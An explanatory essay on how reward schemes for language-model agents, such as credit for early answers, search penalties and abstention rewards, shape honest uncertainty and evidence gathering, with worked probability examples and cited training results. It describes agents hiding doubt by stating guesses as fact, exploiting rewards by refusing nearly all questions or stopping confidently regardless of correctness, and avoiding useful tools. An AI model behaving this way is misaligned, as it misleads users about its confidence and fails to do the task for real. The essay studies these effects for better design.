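# How rewarding early commitments suppresses honest uncertainty and evidence gathering

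## Interim answers, abstention and evidence gathering in plain terms

An interim answer is an answer or forecast that someone gives while they could still get more evidence. A doctor gives one by naming a likely illness before the blood test comes back, and a weather service gives one by publishing Saturday's forecast on Monday. Software agents also give interim answers. These agents are programs built around a large language model, a system that has learned to produce text by training on a very large amount of it. They can search files, run other programs and ask a user questions before replying. Developers train many of them by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries different actions, receives numerical scores and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well.

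If scoring rewards an agent for answering before it has the evidence, the agent may learn to guess, hide its doubt and stop looking for evidence. Human forecasters face a similar difficulty, because paying them also influences what they forecast. The claim about agents combines several causes, which a worked example helps to separate.

### A vague bug report

Suppose an agent maintains the code of a small web shop, and the owner writes, "The order export has been broken since last week, please fix it." The message contains no error text, no steps to reproduce the fault and no description of a correct export. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) sorted the gaps in real bug reports into six categories: the error itself, the expected behaviour, guidance on how to build the fix, outside references, the steps to reproduce the fault, and the software version or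 environment. The owner's message has nearly all of these gaps. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) call a report underspecified only if the missing information would prevent an expert from producing a successful fix, so a short report is not necessarily underspecified.

The agent notices that someone changed the date-handling code last week, and its best guess is that this change caused the problem. It can answer by patching the date code now, ask the owner what goes wrong, search the server's logs first, or abstain by replying that it cannot yet tell what is broken. It has these four kinds of move at each turn.

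Abstention means declining to answer. *Know Your Limits*, a 2024 survey of abstention in language models, also counts partial abstention, such as "I don't know" followed by a guess. The wording matters when an agent still has logs to read, because answering "I don't know" instead of "not yet" ends the investigation.

Evidence gathering is any action the agent takes to learn more before it answers. Asking and searching both count, but they draw on different sources. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, give the example of an airline customer who wants a "later" flight. Only the customer can explain what "later" means, but the ticket number is in the airline's system, so an agent that asks for it wastes the customer's time. In the shop, only the owner knows which date format the export should use, while the agent can find the file that writes the dates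 by reading the code. Li and colleagues' system asks before it searches when the user's goal is unclear, because the goal may determine what is worth looking up.

Reading a log doesn't change the shop's code, but it can inform a later choice. Cognitive scientists call this an epistemic action, and contrast it with a pragmatic action, which advances the task directly. *Before Agents Decide* (Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan, 2026) applies the distinction to language-model agents and pairs it with an old rule from decision theory. For each available epistemic action, the agent estimates how good its later decision would be with the new evidence and subtracts the effort of getting it. It compares the results with committing now, which takes no further effort and adds no evidence, and picks the best option. The value of information is the expected gain in score from seeing a piece of evidence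 before answering, and the agent stops looking when no remaining check is worth the effort.

### Policy, reward and advantage

An *episode* is one complete run of a task. Here it starts when the owner's message arrives and ends when the agent delivers a patch, gives up or runs out of turns. The *policy* is the rule, learned in training, by which the agent chooses its next action. It assigns a probability to each possible action based on everything the agent has seen so far, including the message and any log lines or replies. The agent sees only traces of the fault, so the policy has to work from incomplete information. If an agent never asks questions, its policy gives asking a probability near zero.

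A *reward* is a single number, and training pushes the policy towards the largest expected total over the episode. Designers often discount later rewards by multiplying them by a factor below one for each step of delay. With a factor of 0.9, a point that arrives three steps later counts for about 0.73. An *outcome reward* comes once, at the end, such as 1 if the patch passes the project's tests and 0 if it fails. An *interim reward* comes during the episode. The designer might give the agent a few points for reproducing the fault, or for an early guess at its cause. Both are interim rewards, but only the second is for an interim answer.

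The remaining term concerns how training turns rewards into changes of policy. Many developers use a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The method draws several responses to the same prompt, scores each one, and compares each score with the rest of the group. For response $i$ with reward $r_i$, the *group-normalised advantage* is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

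that is, the distance from the group's average divided by the group's spread. Take four attempts at the export bug, of which one passes the tests. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The successful attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training then makes the first kind of response more likely and the second kind less.

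Under an outcome reward, every token (a word or piece of a word) in a response receives the same advantage. If the successful attempt read the log and then made a pointless edit elsewhere, training reinforces both steps equally. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a version with a reward after each reasoning step. It normalises the step rewards across the group, and each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards for its own step and all later ones. Both versions compare rewards within the group, so when all four attempts fail under an outcome reward, none scores above the average and the rewards don't favour any of them.

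### One question, one belief, one check

The bug case is too complicated for simple arithmetic, so it helps to reduce it to a yes/no question: is the fault in the date code? The agent assigns "yes" a probability of 0.6. It can run one quick test, which gives the right answer 90% of the time whether the fault is there or not.

In a hypothetical set of 100 cases that look like this to the agent, the true answer is yes in 60 and no in 40. The check returns "yes" in 54 of the 60 and, wrongly, in 4 of the 40. A "yes" result is therefore right in 54 of 58 cases, which raises the agent's belief that the answer is yes from 0.6 to about 0.93. The check returns "no" in the other 42 cases, but the true answer is yes in 6 of them, so a "no" result lowers that belief to about 0.14.

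An agent that skips the check should say "yes" and will be right in 60 cases out of the hundred. One that runs the check should give the answer the reading indicates, and will be right in 90. Its beliefs after the check must still average 0.6, because it cannot know beforehand which way the evidence will move them, only that the change will be large. The value of the extra 30 right answers depends on the scoring, the resources the check uses and the reward for an immediate answer, as the next section calculates.

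### Four meanings of "rewarding early commitment"

An agent commits early when it settles on an interim answer and then gives up or cuts back further search, questions or revision. This can be sensible, for example when the first log line identifies the broken function. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (Mehta and Datta, 2026) reserves "premature commitment" for the hazardous case, in which settling early prevents a revision that would have been useful. The paper also distinguishes stability from correctness, since an agent can settle firmly on a wrong interpretation as well as a right one.

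A scoring scheme can encourage early commitment in four ways.

(a) *Interim answers earn points.* The designer may reward each interim answer, or give a larger reward the sooner the right answer comes. *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2025) does the latter, using a reward for correct answers that shrinks exponentially from turn to turn. If the reward halved each turn, a correct answer on the third turn would earn a quarter of the first-turn reward. This is meant to encourage the model to solve problems in fewer turns, and a separate penalty on repeated answers encourages it to try something different after a failure. A wrong first attempt does not end the episode, so a designer can reward early answers without removing the chance to learn more. An agent in the shop could earn points for a quick guess and open the log afterwards.

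(b) *Answering ends or replaces a chance to gather evidence.* *CaRT* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem as a policy with two actions, continue and terminate. In its medical example, continuing means asking the patient another question and getting a reply. Terminating passes the conversation to a diagnostic model, whose single diagnosis determines the reward. The formula includes a discount for delay, but answering ends the questioning even if the designer sets the discount factor to exactly 1, which removes any extra reward for answering sooner. A limit on turns creates a milder form of the same competition. In *InteractComp* (2025), a test of search with ambiguous questions, agents have at most ten rounds and take one action in each, so every action uses up a round that could have gone to a different one.

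(c) *The score records only right or wrong, so expressing doubt earns no points.* Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use the comparison of a school exam that gives one point for a correct answer and none for a blank. An unsure student does best by guessing, and may write "September 30" when the honest answer would be "sometime in autumn". This incentive exists even without interim answers, as in a closed-book final exam, where the student can't gather more evidence and it makes no difference whether they answer early or late.

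(d) *Changing one's answer later brings a penalty.* The penalty may be a deduction written into the score or just embarrassment. Müller and Kirchgässner (2006), in *Are forecasters reluctant to revise their predictions?*, point out that if revisions are penalized, an economic forecaster does best to adjust an old forecast only part of the way towards the new information. Suppose the agent in the example has announced 0.6, runs the check and gets a "no". Its belief is now 0.14, but with a penalty on large changes it might announce 0.3. With a fixed penalty for any revision, however small, the agent would instead leave its forecast alone through minor news and then move it all at once. In both cases the agent has gathered the evidence, but its announcement may not match what it now believes.

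These causes are different, and fixing one can leave the others in place. In a very common setup, the agent may submit one patch and receives 1 if the tests pass and 0 otherwise. It gets no bonus for speed and no penalty for changing its mind, but submitting ends the search, and it earns nothing for expressing doubt. Removing a bonus for early answers would therefore change nothing here. Giving partial credit for "I don't know" would make abstention more attractive, but the agent might then abstain without reading the log. The later sections cover the evidence for each of the four causes separately.

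### Hidden doubt and neglected evidence

Rewarding early commitments can lead an agent to hide its doubt or to fail to gather evidence it could have had. These problems often occur together, so they are easy to treat as one, but each can happen alone.

An agent can hide its doubt even when it has gathered all the evidence it can. Suppose the shop's logs are gone, the owner is away and no test can reproduce the fault. The agent thinks there is a 60% chance that the date code is to blame. It patches that code and writes, "The fault was in the date handling and I have fixed it." It doesn't tell the owner that there is a 40% chance the fault is somewhere else.

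Now suppose the logs are intact and the agent has not opened them. It writes, "I am about 60% sure that the date code is at fault; here is a patch." The statement is honest. Over many similar cases, the agent will be right about six times in ten, so it is perfectly calibrated (its stated confidence matches how often it is right). But the owner still gets a patch with a 60% chance of being right, when briefly reading the logs might have raised that to 90%.

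A trivia question in *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) shows the same split between two models. The question is who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*, and the answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. Suppose nobody is available to clarify which film is meant. A model with information about both films that replies only "Scarlett Johansson" leaves out an ambiguity it could have mentioned. A model with information about only the later film may give the same reply without any uncertainty to report, and if it had a search engine, its failure was not using it. Tang and colleagues therefore distinguish a question's ambiguity from the part of it that a given model can recognise and answer.

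Neglected evidence is hard to spot when the result happens to be right. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that must refund a duplicate charge. The agent may pick the correct charge, refund the correct amount and receive confirmation without having checked that the charge was a duplicate. The final accounts would show nothing wrong. An agent can also neglect evidence when it abstains, even if it is candid about its doubt. Lin and colleagues require an agent that should not issue a refund to investigate first and establish why, and they count an earlier refusal as a failure.

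Hiding doubt and failing to gather evidence are separate problems, so a remedy for one may not fix the other. A proper scoring rule, under which reporting one's true belief gives the best expected score, directly discourages hiding doubt, but it may not reward a search enough to justify the effort. A test for one problem can also miss the other. Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *From Passive to Active Reasoning*, separate passive reasoning, where the model receives all the information it needs at the start, from active reasoning, where it must obtain what is missing. A test of passive reasoning can reveal that a model overstates its confidence, but not that it would fail to look for evidence, because the test supplies everything the model needs.

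## When payment for an early answer outweighs the value of more evidence

The agent working on the export bug assigns a probability of 0.6 to the fault being in the date code. One quick test would raise its chance of answering correctly to 0.9. Whether it should run the test depends on what it gives up by doing so. Statisticians call this a stopping problem, in which the agent at each step either answers or gives up something to gather more evidence and then faces the same choice again.

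### Where the stopping problem comes from

The mathematics dates from the Second World War. An online lecture, QuantEcon's *A Bayesian Formulation of Friedman and Wald's Problem*, traces it to a problem that reached Milton Friedman and W. Allen Wallis while they were analysts at the US government's Statistical Research Group. The statistician Abraham Wald solved it and published the method in 1945 in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* and *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action*. An investigator using Wald's method first chooses what risk of each wrong decision to accept, then keeps examining cases until the total evidence is strong enough to decide between two actions, so the sample size isn't fixed beforehand.

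An agent in training has no such choice, because the reward sets the penalties for mistakes and delay. Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick (1949), in *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, included penalties for both taking the wrong action and sampling. They solved the problem by backward induction, which finds the best expected score at the last possible step, when the agent must answer, and then works back one step at a time. Wald and Wolfowitz (1950), in *Bayes Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, studied the same choice with a sampling penalty proportional to the number of observations. With two possible truths, the best policy is to stop if the agent's belief is close enough to 0 or 1 and to keep looking in the range between. Rewarding early answers narrows that range and can eliminate it.

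In the 1960s the engineer Ronald Howard asked how much a decision-maker should pay for a piece of evidence before seeing it. He set an upper limit by imagining a clairvoyant who is always right. A clairvoyant would raise the agent's expected accuracy from 0.6 to 1, so evidence about the date code can be worth at most 0.4 points, and the quick test is worth 0.3.

Under right-or-wrong scoring, evidence has value only if it could change the answer. Suppose the agent can run a second test that is as accurate as the first and errs independently. If the first test returned "yes", a "no" from the second would bring the belief back to 0.6. The agent would still answer "yes", so the second test on its own is worth nothing. If the first returned "no", a "yes" from the second would raise the belief from 0.14 to 0.6 and reverse the answer, so the second test is worth about 0.04.

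Looking only one step ahead can mislead, though. After a first "yes", two further tests would reverse the answer if both returned "no". Running a second test, and a third if the second returns "no", is worth nearly 0.05 before costs. Backward induction finds this value, but an agent that judges each test separately would miss it and stop too soon.

### The same test under six kinds of payment

In this example, a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer earns none. The table compares answering immediately, without testing, to running the single test first.

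| What the designer pays for | Answer at once | Test first | Answering at once wins when |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final answer only | 0.6 | 0.9 | never |
| Answers in two turns, the first with weight $w$; testing uses up the first | $0.6w + 0.6$ | 0.9 | $w > 0.5$ |
| Answers in $T$ turns of equal weight; testing uses up one | $0.6T$ | $0.9(T-1)$ | $T < 3$ |
| One answer, multiplied by $\gamma$ for each turn of delay | 0.6 | $0.9\gamma$ | $\gamma < 2/3$ |
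| One answer, with a charge $c$ for the test | 0.6 | $0.9 - c$ | $c > 0.3$ |
| Answers in two turns, with testing and answering possible in the same turn | $0.6w + 0.6$ | $0.6w + 0.9$ | never |

In the second row, an agent that answers immediately expects $0.6w$ for its first answer and 0.6 for its second, because it learns nothing in between. An interim answer worth just over half as much as the final one is therefore enough to deter the agent from running a test that would have removed three quarters of its errors.

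Testing becomes worthwhile again when the agent has enough turns. The test forfeits 0.6 in the turn it occupies and adds 0.3 to every later turn, so the agent needs more than two later turns to come out ahead. Over three turns, testing first and never testing both earn 1.8. Over ten, testing first earns 8.1 and never testing earns 6. Postponing the test leaves fewer turns that benefit from the better answer, and near the end of an episode too few remain to make up for the points lost by testing.

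The thresholds for a discount or a charge are easier to reach than they look, because evidence often takes several steps to collect. With a discount factor of 0.9, the test still earns 0.81 after one turn's delay. If the agent needs four turns to set up and run the test, the expected reward falls to 0.59, slightly less than it would get for guessing. Similarly, a charge of 0.1 per question wouldn't deter an agent from asking one question, but an agent that must ask four to reach the same accuracy would do better to guess.

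In the last row, the control case, the agent states its best guess, collects the interim credit and runs the test in the same turn. The test adds 0.3 whatever the value of $w$, so even a very large interim credit doesn't deter the agent from running it. Interim credit discourages evidence gathering here only if the agent has to give up the credit to run the test.

### A general condition

Gathering evidence pays when the improvement in later answers, multiplied by the weight those answers carry, exceeds the credit lost by waiting plus the direct cost:

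$$(q - p)\,W > L + c.$$

Here $p$ is the expected score of answering now, $q$ is the expected score of answering after seeing the evidence, $W$ is the total weight of the answers still to come, $L$ is the credit lost by waiting, and $c$ is the cost of looking. In the two-turn case $L$ is $0.6w$, and in the control case it is zero. A discount changes both sides, making $W$ equal to $\gamma$ and $L$ equal to $0.6(1-\gamma)$. If answering ends the episode, as in CaRT's medical interviews, the agent compares one answer now with one answer later, so $W$ is 1 unless there is a discount.

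For an ideal reasoner, $q$ is never smaller than $p$, because it can ignore evidence that doesn't help. Language models don't always manage this. In *AutoSearch*, Sun, Chong and colleagues (2026) made a 14-billion-parameter model search a fixed number of times before answering. On Natural Questions, a set of fairly simple factual questions, accuracy was close to its best after one search. On Bamboogle, where the model must combine several facts, accuracy peaked at three searches and then declined. More searching can therefore make answers worse even when it carries no penalty, so an agent that stops early is not always responding to a bad incentive.

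### Credit for "not yet"

A designer can also reward the agent for admitting that it isn't ready. Suppose "not yet" earns a fraction $r$ of the interim credit and the agent can run its test in that turn. The agent then loses only $(0.6 - r)w$ by waiting, instead of $0.6w$. If $r$ is 0.3, the agent answers immediately only if $w$ exceeds 1, twice the earlier threshold. If $r$ is 0.6 or more, the interim credit no longer deters testing.

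This credit reduces what the agent loses by waiting, but it doesn't reward running the test. The agent can say "not yet" and collect the credit without running the test if the test would lower its reward by more than 0.3. A very high credit, such as 0.9 in every turn, would keep the agent saying "not yet" even after a "no" from the test, because its best answer would then have an 86% chance of being right.

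The effect changes completely if abstaining ends the episode. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) derives the rule for that case, which is to abstain when the expected value of continuing falls below the reward for abstaining. Suppose running the test reduces the agent's reward by 0.25. Testing first is then worth 0.65 and guessing is worth 0.6, so the agent tests. If the designer now offers 0.7 for a final "I don't know", the agent abstains immediately and skips the test it would otherwise have run.

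Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, saw an extreme version of this while training search agents. They gave a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed amount for a refusal, which ended the search. When they trained a model from scratch, a refusal reward of just 0.05 led it to refuse 99.9% of questions. By the rule above, refusing for 0.05 makes sense only if the chance of success is below 5%, yet the same model reached 49% accuracy when refusals earned no reward. This is probably because training weighs the refusal reward against the agent's ability at the start, before it has learned to search. A model that first learned from 5,000 search examples written by a stronger model refused only 24% of questions, even with a refusal reward of 0.2.

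### Free searches and surplus searches

Most experiments on this trade-off train agents to answer factual questions with a search engine. The models are small by current standards, usually 3 to 14 billion parameters, and many of the agents are limited to four or five searches. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how the incentive works than of how strong it is in today's largest agents, which can work for hours.

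Researchers call the two possible errors over-search and under-search. *Search Wisely* (2025) defines over-search as searching when the model could have reached the same answer from its own knowledge and the earlier steps, and under-search as a step without a search that produces a wrong answer. *HiPRAG* (2025) checks for both errors during training. To detect over-search, it has the model redo a search step without searching and compares the results. To detect under-search, it asks a second model whether the steps without a search are correct. The measure of under-search is rather loose because it counts reasoning errors that no search would have prevented.

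If searching is free and only the final answer counts, $L$ and $c$ are both zero, and any chance of improving the answer justifies another search. Agents in training behave this way. When Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) rewarded only the final answer in *SAAS*, attempts without any search had almost disappeared by the fiftieth training step, and later in training about half of all searches came after the agent already had enough evidence. Rewarding only the outcome can therefore produce too much searching as well as too little. Searches take time and money, so designers have a good reason to penalize them.

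The effect of a discount depends on whether it counts steps or submitted answers. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) lists ReasonRAG, which values a step by sampling several continuations and reducing each one's score according to its number of steps. This favours short searches. *WebSeer* (2025) instead reduces the reward with each answer the agent submits, which penalizes premature answers but not searching. With a factor of 0.8, the export agent would earn 0.72 by testing first and submitting once, but 0.58 by guessing, testing and then resubmitting.

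### Penalties that also removed useful searches

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ProMMSearchAgent*, provide an unusually clean comparison. They trained the same model on the same questions about images with two rewards, both of which gave 90% of the weight to the final answer and 10% to correct formatting. One of them also multiplied the credit for the answer by 0.9 if the agent had used any tool. Tool use and accuracy fell on all five tests:

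| Test | Questions with tool use: no penalty | With penalty | Accuracy: no penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FVQA-test | 99.9% | 83.4% | 61.6% | 56.9% |
| InfoSeek | 100% | 83.2% | 52.1% | 49.7% |
| SimpleVQA | 99.0% | 63.4% | 58.5% | 54.7% |
| LiveVQA | 100% | 88.4% | 32.3% | 29.1% |
| MMSearch | 100% | 91.2% | 58.5% | 48.2% |

Yan and colleagues call the resulting policy "tool-shy". The penalty reduced tool use more than the stopping condition would predict. Ignoring the small formatting term, an agent should skip a tool only if $p$ is greater than $0.9q$, which means the tool would raise its chance of success by less than a ninth. The export agent would still run its test, because its expected reward is 0.81 with the test and 0.6 without it. On LiveVQA, the untrained model answered only 8% of questions correctly without tools, so skipping them should rarely have been worthwhile.

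The training method, GRPO, may explain part of this. Suppose all eight attempts at an easy question succeed, four with a tool and four without. Those with the tool get a reward of 0.91 and those without get 1, but GRPO divides by the group's spread, which turns this small gap into advantages of −1 and +1, as large as if half the attempts had been wrong. The agent may then carry the habit of skipping the tool over to harder questions.

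Accuracy on MMSearch fell by 10.3 points while tool use fell by only 8.8, so skipped tools can't account for the whole loss. The agent may also have searched less skilfully, or chance may have contributed, since the test has just 171 questions and the drop amounts to about 18 of them. The consistent direction of the results across the five tests is better evidence than the size of this one drop.

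Tang and colleagues also tried a fixed penalty on search calls. Searching declined sharply, accuracy stayed below that of the agent trained on answers alone, and training collapsed around step 250. They don't give the size of the penalty, so readers can't compare it with the value of the lost searches.

The timing of the penalty also matters. Tang and colleagues' full method trains the agent on answers alone until it stops improving, and only then applies a penalty of 0.05 for each search it classes as surplus. With a 3-billion-parameter model, this gave 45.8% accuracy with 1.13 searches per question. When they applied the penalty from the start, the agent made 0.95 searches per question and accuracy fell to 40.9%. They attribute the loss to restricting the agent before it could use the search tool reliably. The condition above helps to explain this, because $q$ depends on skill. If a beginner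 misreads test results so often that following them is right only 62% of the time, the test is worth 0.02, and a penalty of 0.05 is enough to deter the beginner from testing. The beginner then misses the practice that would have made the test worth 0.3.

Rewarding a model for stopping can have a similar effect to penalizing it for searching. In *MetaRAG*, Qi, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked a 3-billion-parameter model at each step whether it could answer confidently, and gave it a small bonus when its action matched its reply, but only if the final answer was right. Across seven tests, the agent averaged 1.60 searches and 41.7% accuracy. A version that discouraged only needless searches averaged 1.33 searches and 41.3%, while one that discouraged only premature answers averaged 2.56 and 42.4%. These differences in accuracy are small, and the most accurate version made almost twice as many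 searches as the least accurate. Accuracy fell more clearly, to 39.6%, when Qi and colleagues also gave the bonus for wrong answers. The agent could then earn a reward by stopping confidently whether or not it was right, and it averaged only 1.12 searches.

### Penalties that removed mostly waste

Sun and colleagues based their reward on something close to the control case. After every search, they prompt the agent for an interim answer, which neither ends the search nor uses a search step. They know the right answer during training, so they can find the first search after which the agent gets it right. They reward the searches up to that point, with more for reaching it sooner, and penalise the later ones. If the agent never gets the answer right, they give a small reward for each search, which encourages it to keep looking.

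Across six tests of a 3-billion-parameter model, adding this part of the reward cut searches from 3.28 to 1.36 per question, while accuracy rose from 43.3% to 44.3%. Most of the eliminated searches were evidently unnecessary. Accuracy fell by about half a point on Natural Questions and slightly more on Bamboogle, but rose by almost three points on HotpotQA, which, like Bamboogle, requires combining facts.

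Tang and colleagues likewise penalize only surplus searches. For each question, the agent makes four attempts with search and four without. If at least two attempts without search succeed, every search counts as unnecessary. If none does but some attempts with search succeed, only searches beyond the fewest used in a successful attempt are penalized. If the comparison is unclear, no searches are penalized. With a 7-billion-parameter model, this method reduced searches per question to 0.97, from 2.94 with outcome reward alone, while average accuracy fell only from 50.2% to 48.7%. Some of the removed searches had been useful, and the loss was larger on some questions that need several facts. Accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 57.6% to 53.6%, while on TriviaQA, a simpler quiz, it hardly changed.

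A lucky guess can also distort this kind of reward. *LightSearcher* (2025) records the fewest tool calls that have led to a correct answer to each question, and penalises later attempts that use more. This is reasonable for questions that are hard to guess. But on a yes/no question like the one about the date code, an agent that varies its guesses will soon be right without running any tests, and any test it runs after that will count as excess.

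Some designers reward searching instead. Yan and colleagues tried a bonus for any tool call, needed or not. The agent used tools on nearly every question, as it had with no bonus, and its accuracy on MMSearch was 46.8%, even lower than under the penalty. They had more success with a bonus for using tools on questions that the model had failed in eight unaided attempts and for answering directly on the rest. On SimpleVQA, this reduced tool use from 99.0% to 74.7% without lowering accuracy, though accuracy on MMSearch was about three points lower than with no bonus.

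*LexiHorizon* (2026) increases the reward for an answer by 0.5% for each tool call, up to 15% at thirty calls. An agent whose answer gets no credit therefore earns no bonus, however long it searched. But a correct answer earns 1.01 after two calls and 1.15 after thirty, so the agent has a reason to keep searching even when it already knows the answer.

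## Scoring rules that reward honest probabilities and further evidence

Under right-or-wrong scoring, an agent that is 60% sure that the fault is in the date code and one that is 93% sure both answer "yes", and both get a point if they are right. To score them differently, the designer has to ask for a probability and score that. The scoring formula then determines whether the agent does best by reporting its true belief, and how much it gains by gathering more evidence before answering.

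### Scores that make honesty the best policy

The most obvious scoring rule, which gives an agent a score equal to the probability it assigned to the true answer, rewards exaggeration. Under this rule, a report of 0.6 for yes scores 0.6 if the answer is yes and 0.4 if it is no. An agent that believes 0.6 and says so expects a score of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, but it expects 0.6 if it claims to be certain of yes.

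A scoring rule is *proper* if no other report has a better expected score than the agent's true belief, and *strictly proper* if every other report has a worse one. The two best-known strictly proper rules are the Brier score, which Glenn Brier published in 1950 for checking weather forecasts, and the logarithmic score. Let $r$ be the reported probability of "yes", and let $y$ be 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. Then

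$$S_{\text{Brier}} = 1-(r-y)^2, \qquad S_{\text{log}} = y\ln r + (1-y)\ln(1-r).$$

Many authors write the Brier score as the penalty $(r-y)^2$ alone. Subtracting this penalty from 1 makes higher scores better and keeps them between 0 and 1.

It takes one line to prove that the Brier score rewards honesty. If the agent believes "yes" with probability $b$ and reports $r$, its expected penalty is

$$b(1-r)^2 + (1-b)r^2 = b(1-b) + (r-b)^2.$$

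The agent's report doesn't affect the first term, and the second is zero only when $r = b$. An agent that believes 0.6 and reports 0.9 therefore loses 0.09 on average compared with reporting 0.6. For the logarithmic score, the slope of the expected score is $b/r - (1-b)/(1-r)$, which is also zero only at $r = b$.

The two rules differ most in how they treat confident mistakes. If the agent reports 0.99 and the answer is no, its Brier score is about 0.02, close to the minimum of zero. Its logarithmic score is −4.6, and that score falls without limit as the report approaches 1.

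Right-or-wrong scoring is also proper if the designer treats any report above 0.5 as a "yes", because the agent can't gain by lying about its probability. The rule isn't strictly proper, though, because reports of 0.51 and 0.99 earn the same score.

### Evidence is worth more where the curve bends

For any fixed report, the expected score plotted against the agent's belief $b$ is a straight line. Under a proper rule, honest reporting gives the highest expected score at every belief. An honest agent's expected score, $G(b)$, therefore follows the upper edge of these lines, which is a convex curve, one that never bends downwards. For the Brier score, $G(b) = 1 - b(1-b)$, which is lowest at 0.5 and reaches 1 when $b$ is 0 or 1.

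The statistician Leonard Savage showed in 1971 that this also works in reverse. Any convex curve produces a proper rule through the formula

$$S(r,y) = G(r) + G'(r)(y-r),$$

where $G'$ is the slope, and a strictly convex curve produces a strictly proper rule. Choosing a proper rule therefore amounts to choosing a curve.

The same curve gives the value of information. Before running a check, the agent expects $G$ at its current belief. Afterwards it expects the average of $G$ over the beliefs it might then hold. Those beliefs average out to the current one, so a straight line would give no gain, and any gain comes from the bend. Chen and Yu (2021), in *Optimal Scoring Rule Design*, define the gain from a signal as this difference,

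$$\text{value of information} = \mathbb{E}[G(\text{belief after})] - G(\text{belief before}).$$

In the export example, the agent starts with a belief of 0.6, where its expected Brier score $G$ is 1 − 0.24 = 0.76. The test moves its belief to 0.93 with probability 0.58 and to 0.14 with probability 0.42. The average of $G$ over those two beliefs is about 0.911, so the test raises the expected score by about 0.151. For the Brier score, this gain always equals the variance of the agent's belief after the test.

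Suppose the agent already believes "yes" with probability 0.9 and can run a check that is right 80% of the time. A "yes" result raises its belief to 0.97 and a "no" result lowers it to 0.69. The agent will answer "yes" in both cases, so the check doesn't improve its expected score under right-or-wrong scoring. With the Brier score, the check raises the expected score from 0.91 to about 0.925.

| Score | Belief 0.6, check right 90% of the time | Belief 0.9, check right 80% of the time |
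|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 0.300 | 0 |
| Brier | 0.151 | 0.015 |
| Logarithmic | 0.355 | 0.073 |

The logarithmic score has a different scale from the other two, so values are best compared within each row. The second check is worth a tenth as much as the first under the Brier score and a fifth as much under the logarithmic score, whose curve bends more sharply near certainty.

The second check may be useful to the shop's owner even though it can't change the agent's answer. An owner who hears "69%" instead of "97%" might test the patch on a copy of the shop before installing it.

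However, the Brier score gives a weaker incentive to run the first test than right-or-wrong scoring does. With both scores on a scale from 0 to 1, the Brier score justifies a cost of up to 0.151, about half of what right-or-wrong scoring justifies. Making a rule strictly proper therefore doesn't always increase the incentive to gather evidence.

### Which rule rewards research the most?

Doubling every score doubles the value of any check, so a designer with no limit on payments could make any research worthwhile for the agent. When payments are limited or the designer wants to keep them low, the best scoring rule depends on what the designer knows about the agent and its evidence.

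In *Optimal Forecasting Incentives* (1989), the economist Kent Osband studied a planner who asks an agent to forecast the average of an uncertain quantity. The agent can make its forecast more precise at a constant cost per unit of precision, where precision is one divided by the variance of the error. The planner can't verify the cost or the precision, and wants to minimise the sum of its payments to the agent and its losses from bad forecasts.

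If the planner deducts $k$ times the squared error, an agent with precision $n$ loses $k/n$ on average through its own imprecision and spends $cn$ on research. It does best at $n = \sqrt{k/c}$, so the planner has to quadruple the penalty to double the precision. Osband also found that when agents' expertise is unknown, making them compete is much more valuable than letting them reveal it by their choice of contract. These results assume that each unit of precision costs the same, but an agent fixing software may find one decisive log file and then nothing else useful.

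#### One check and a known starting belief

Suppose the agent can make only one check, and the designer knows what the agent believes beforehand. Chen and Yu prove that for a yes/no question, a V-shaped curve with its point at the starting belief gives the largest value of information when the designer limits only the expected payment to an honest agent. In *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, Liu and Saona (2026) note in their review of earlier work that the V shape is also optimal when every individual payment must stay within fixed limits.

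In practice, a V-shaped rule offers the agent a choice of two bets. For the export bug, with payments between 0 and 1, the designer could offer these terms:

- An agent that reports more than 0.6 gets 1 if the answer is yes and nothing if it is no.
- An agent that reports less than 0.6 gets 1 if the answer is no and 1/3 if it is yes.

At a belief of 0.6, both bets are worth 0.6. After the test, the agent takes the better bet for its new belief and expects a score of 0.92, so the test is worth 0.32, slightly more than under right-or-wrong scoring. The advantage is larger for the agent that starts at 0.9. With the point of the V at 0.9, its check is worth 0.06, compared with 0.015 under the Brier score. The V bends only at the agent's starting belief, so any movement away from that belief increases the expected score.

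This makes the rule sensitive to the designer's guess about the agent's starting belief. If the designer puts the point at 0.6 but the agent starts at 0.9, its check can only move that belief to 0.69 or 0.97. Both are above 0.6, so the check is worth nothing under the rule.

A V-shaped rule also isn't strictly proper, since reports of 0.61 and 0.99 earn the same. The designer can fix this by basing a small part of the payment on the Brier score. If that part is 5%, an honest report is again strictly best, and the test on the export bug is still worth about 0.31.

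If the limit on payments applies only to their average, Chen and Yu's optimal rule for a starting belief of 0.9 pays 1 for a correct report above 0.9 and deducts 9 for a wrong one. That may be acceptable as a reward in a computer program, but few human forecasters would agree to it.

#### Partial knowledge of the evidence

Chen and Yu mainly study a designer who knows only which sources of evidence are possible, such as a teacher whose students differ in how much they learn by marking an assignment carefully. The designer chooses the rule with the largest gain in the worst case. If the set of possible sources is finite, an efficient algorithm can find an optimal curve made of straight pieces.

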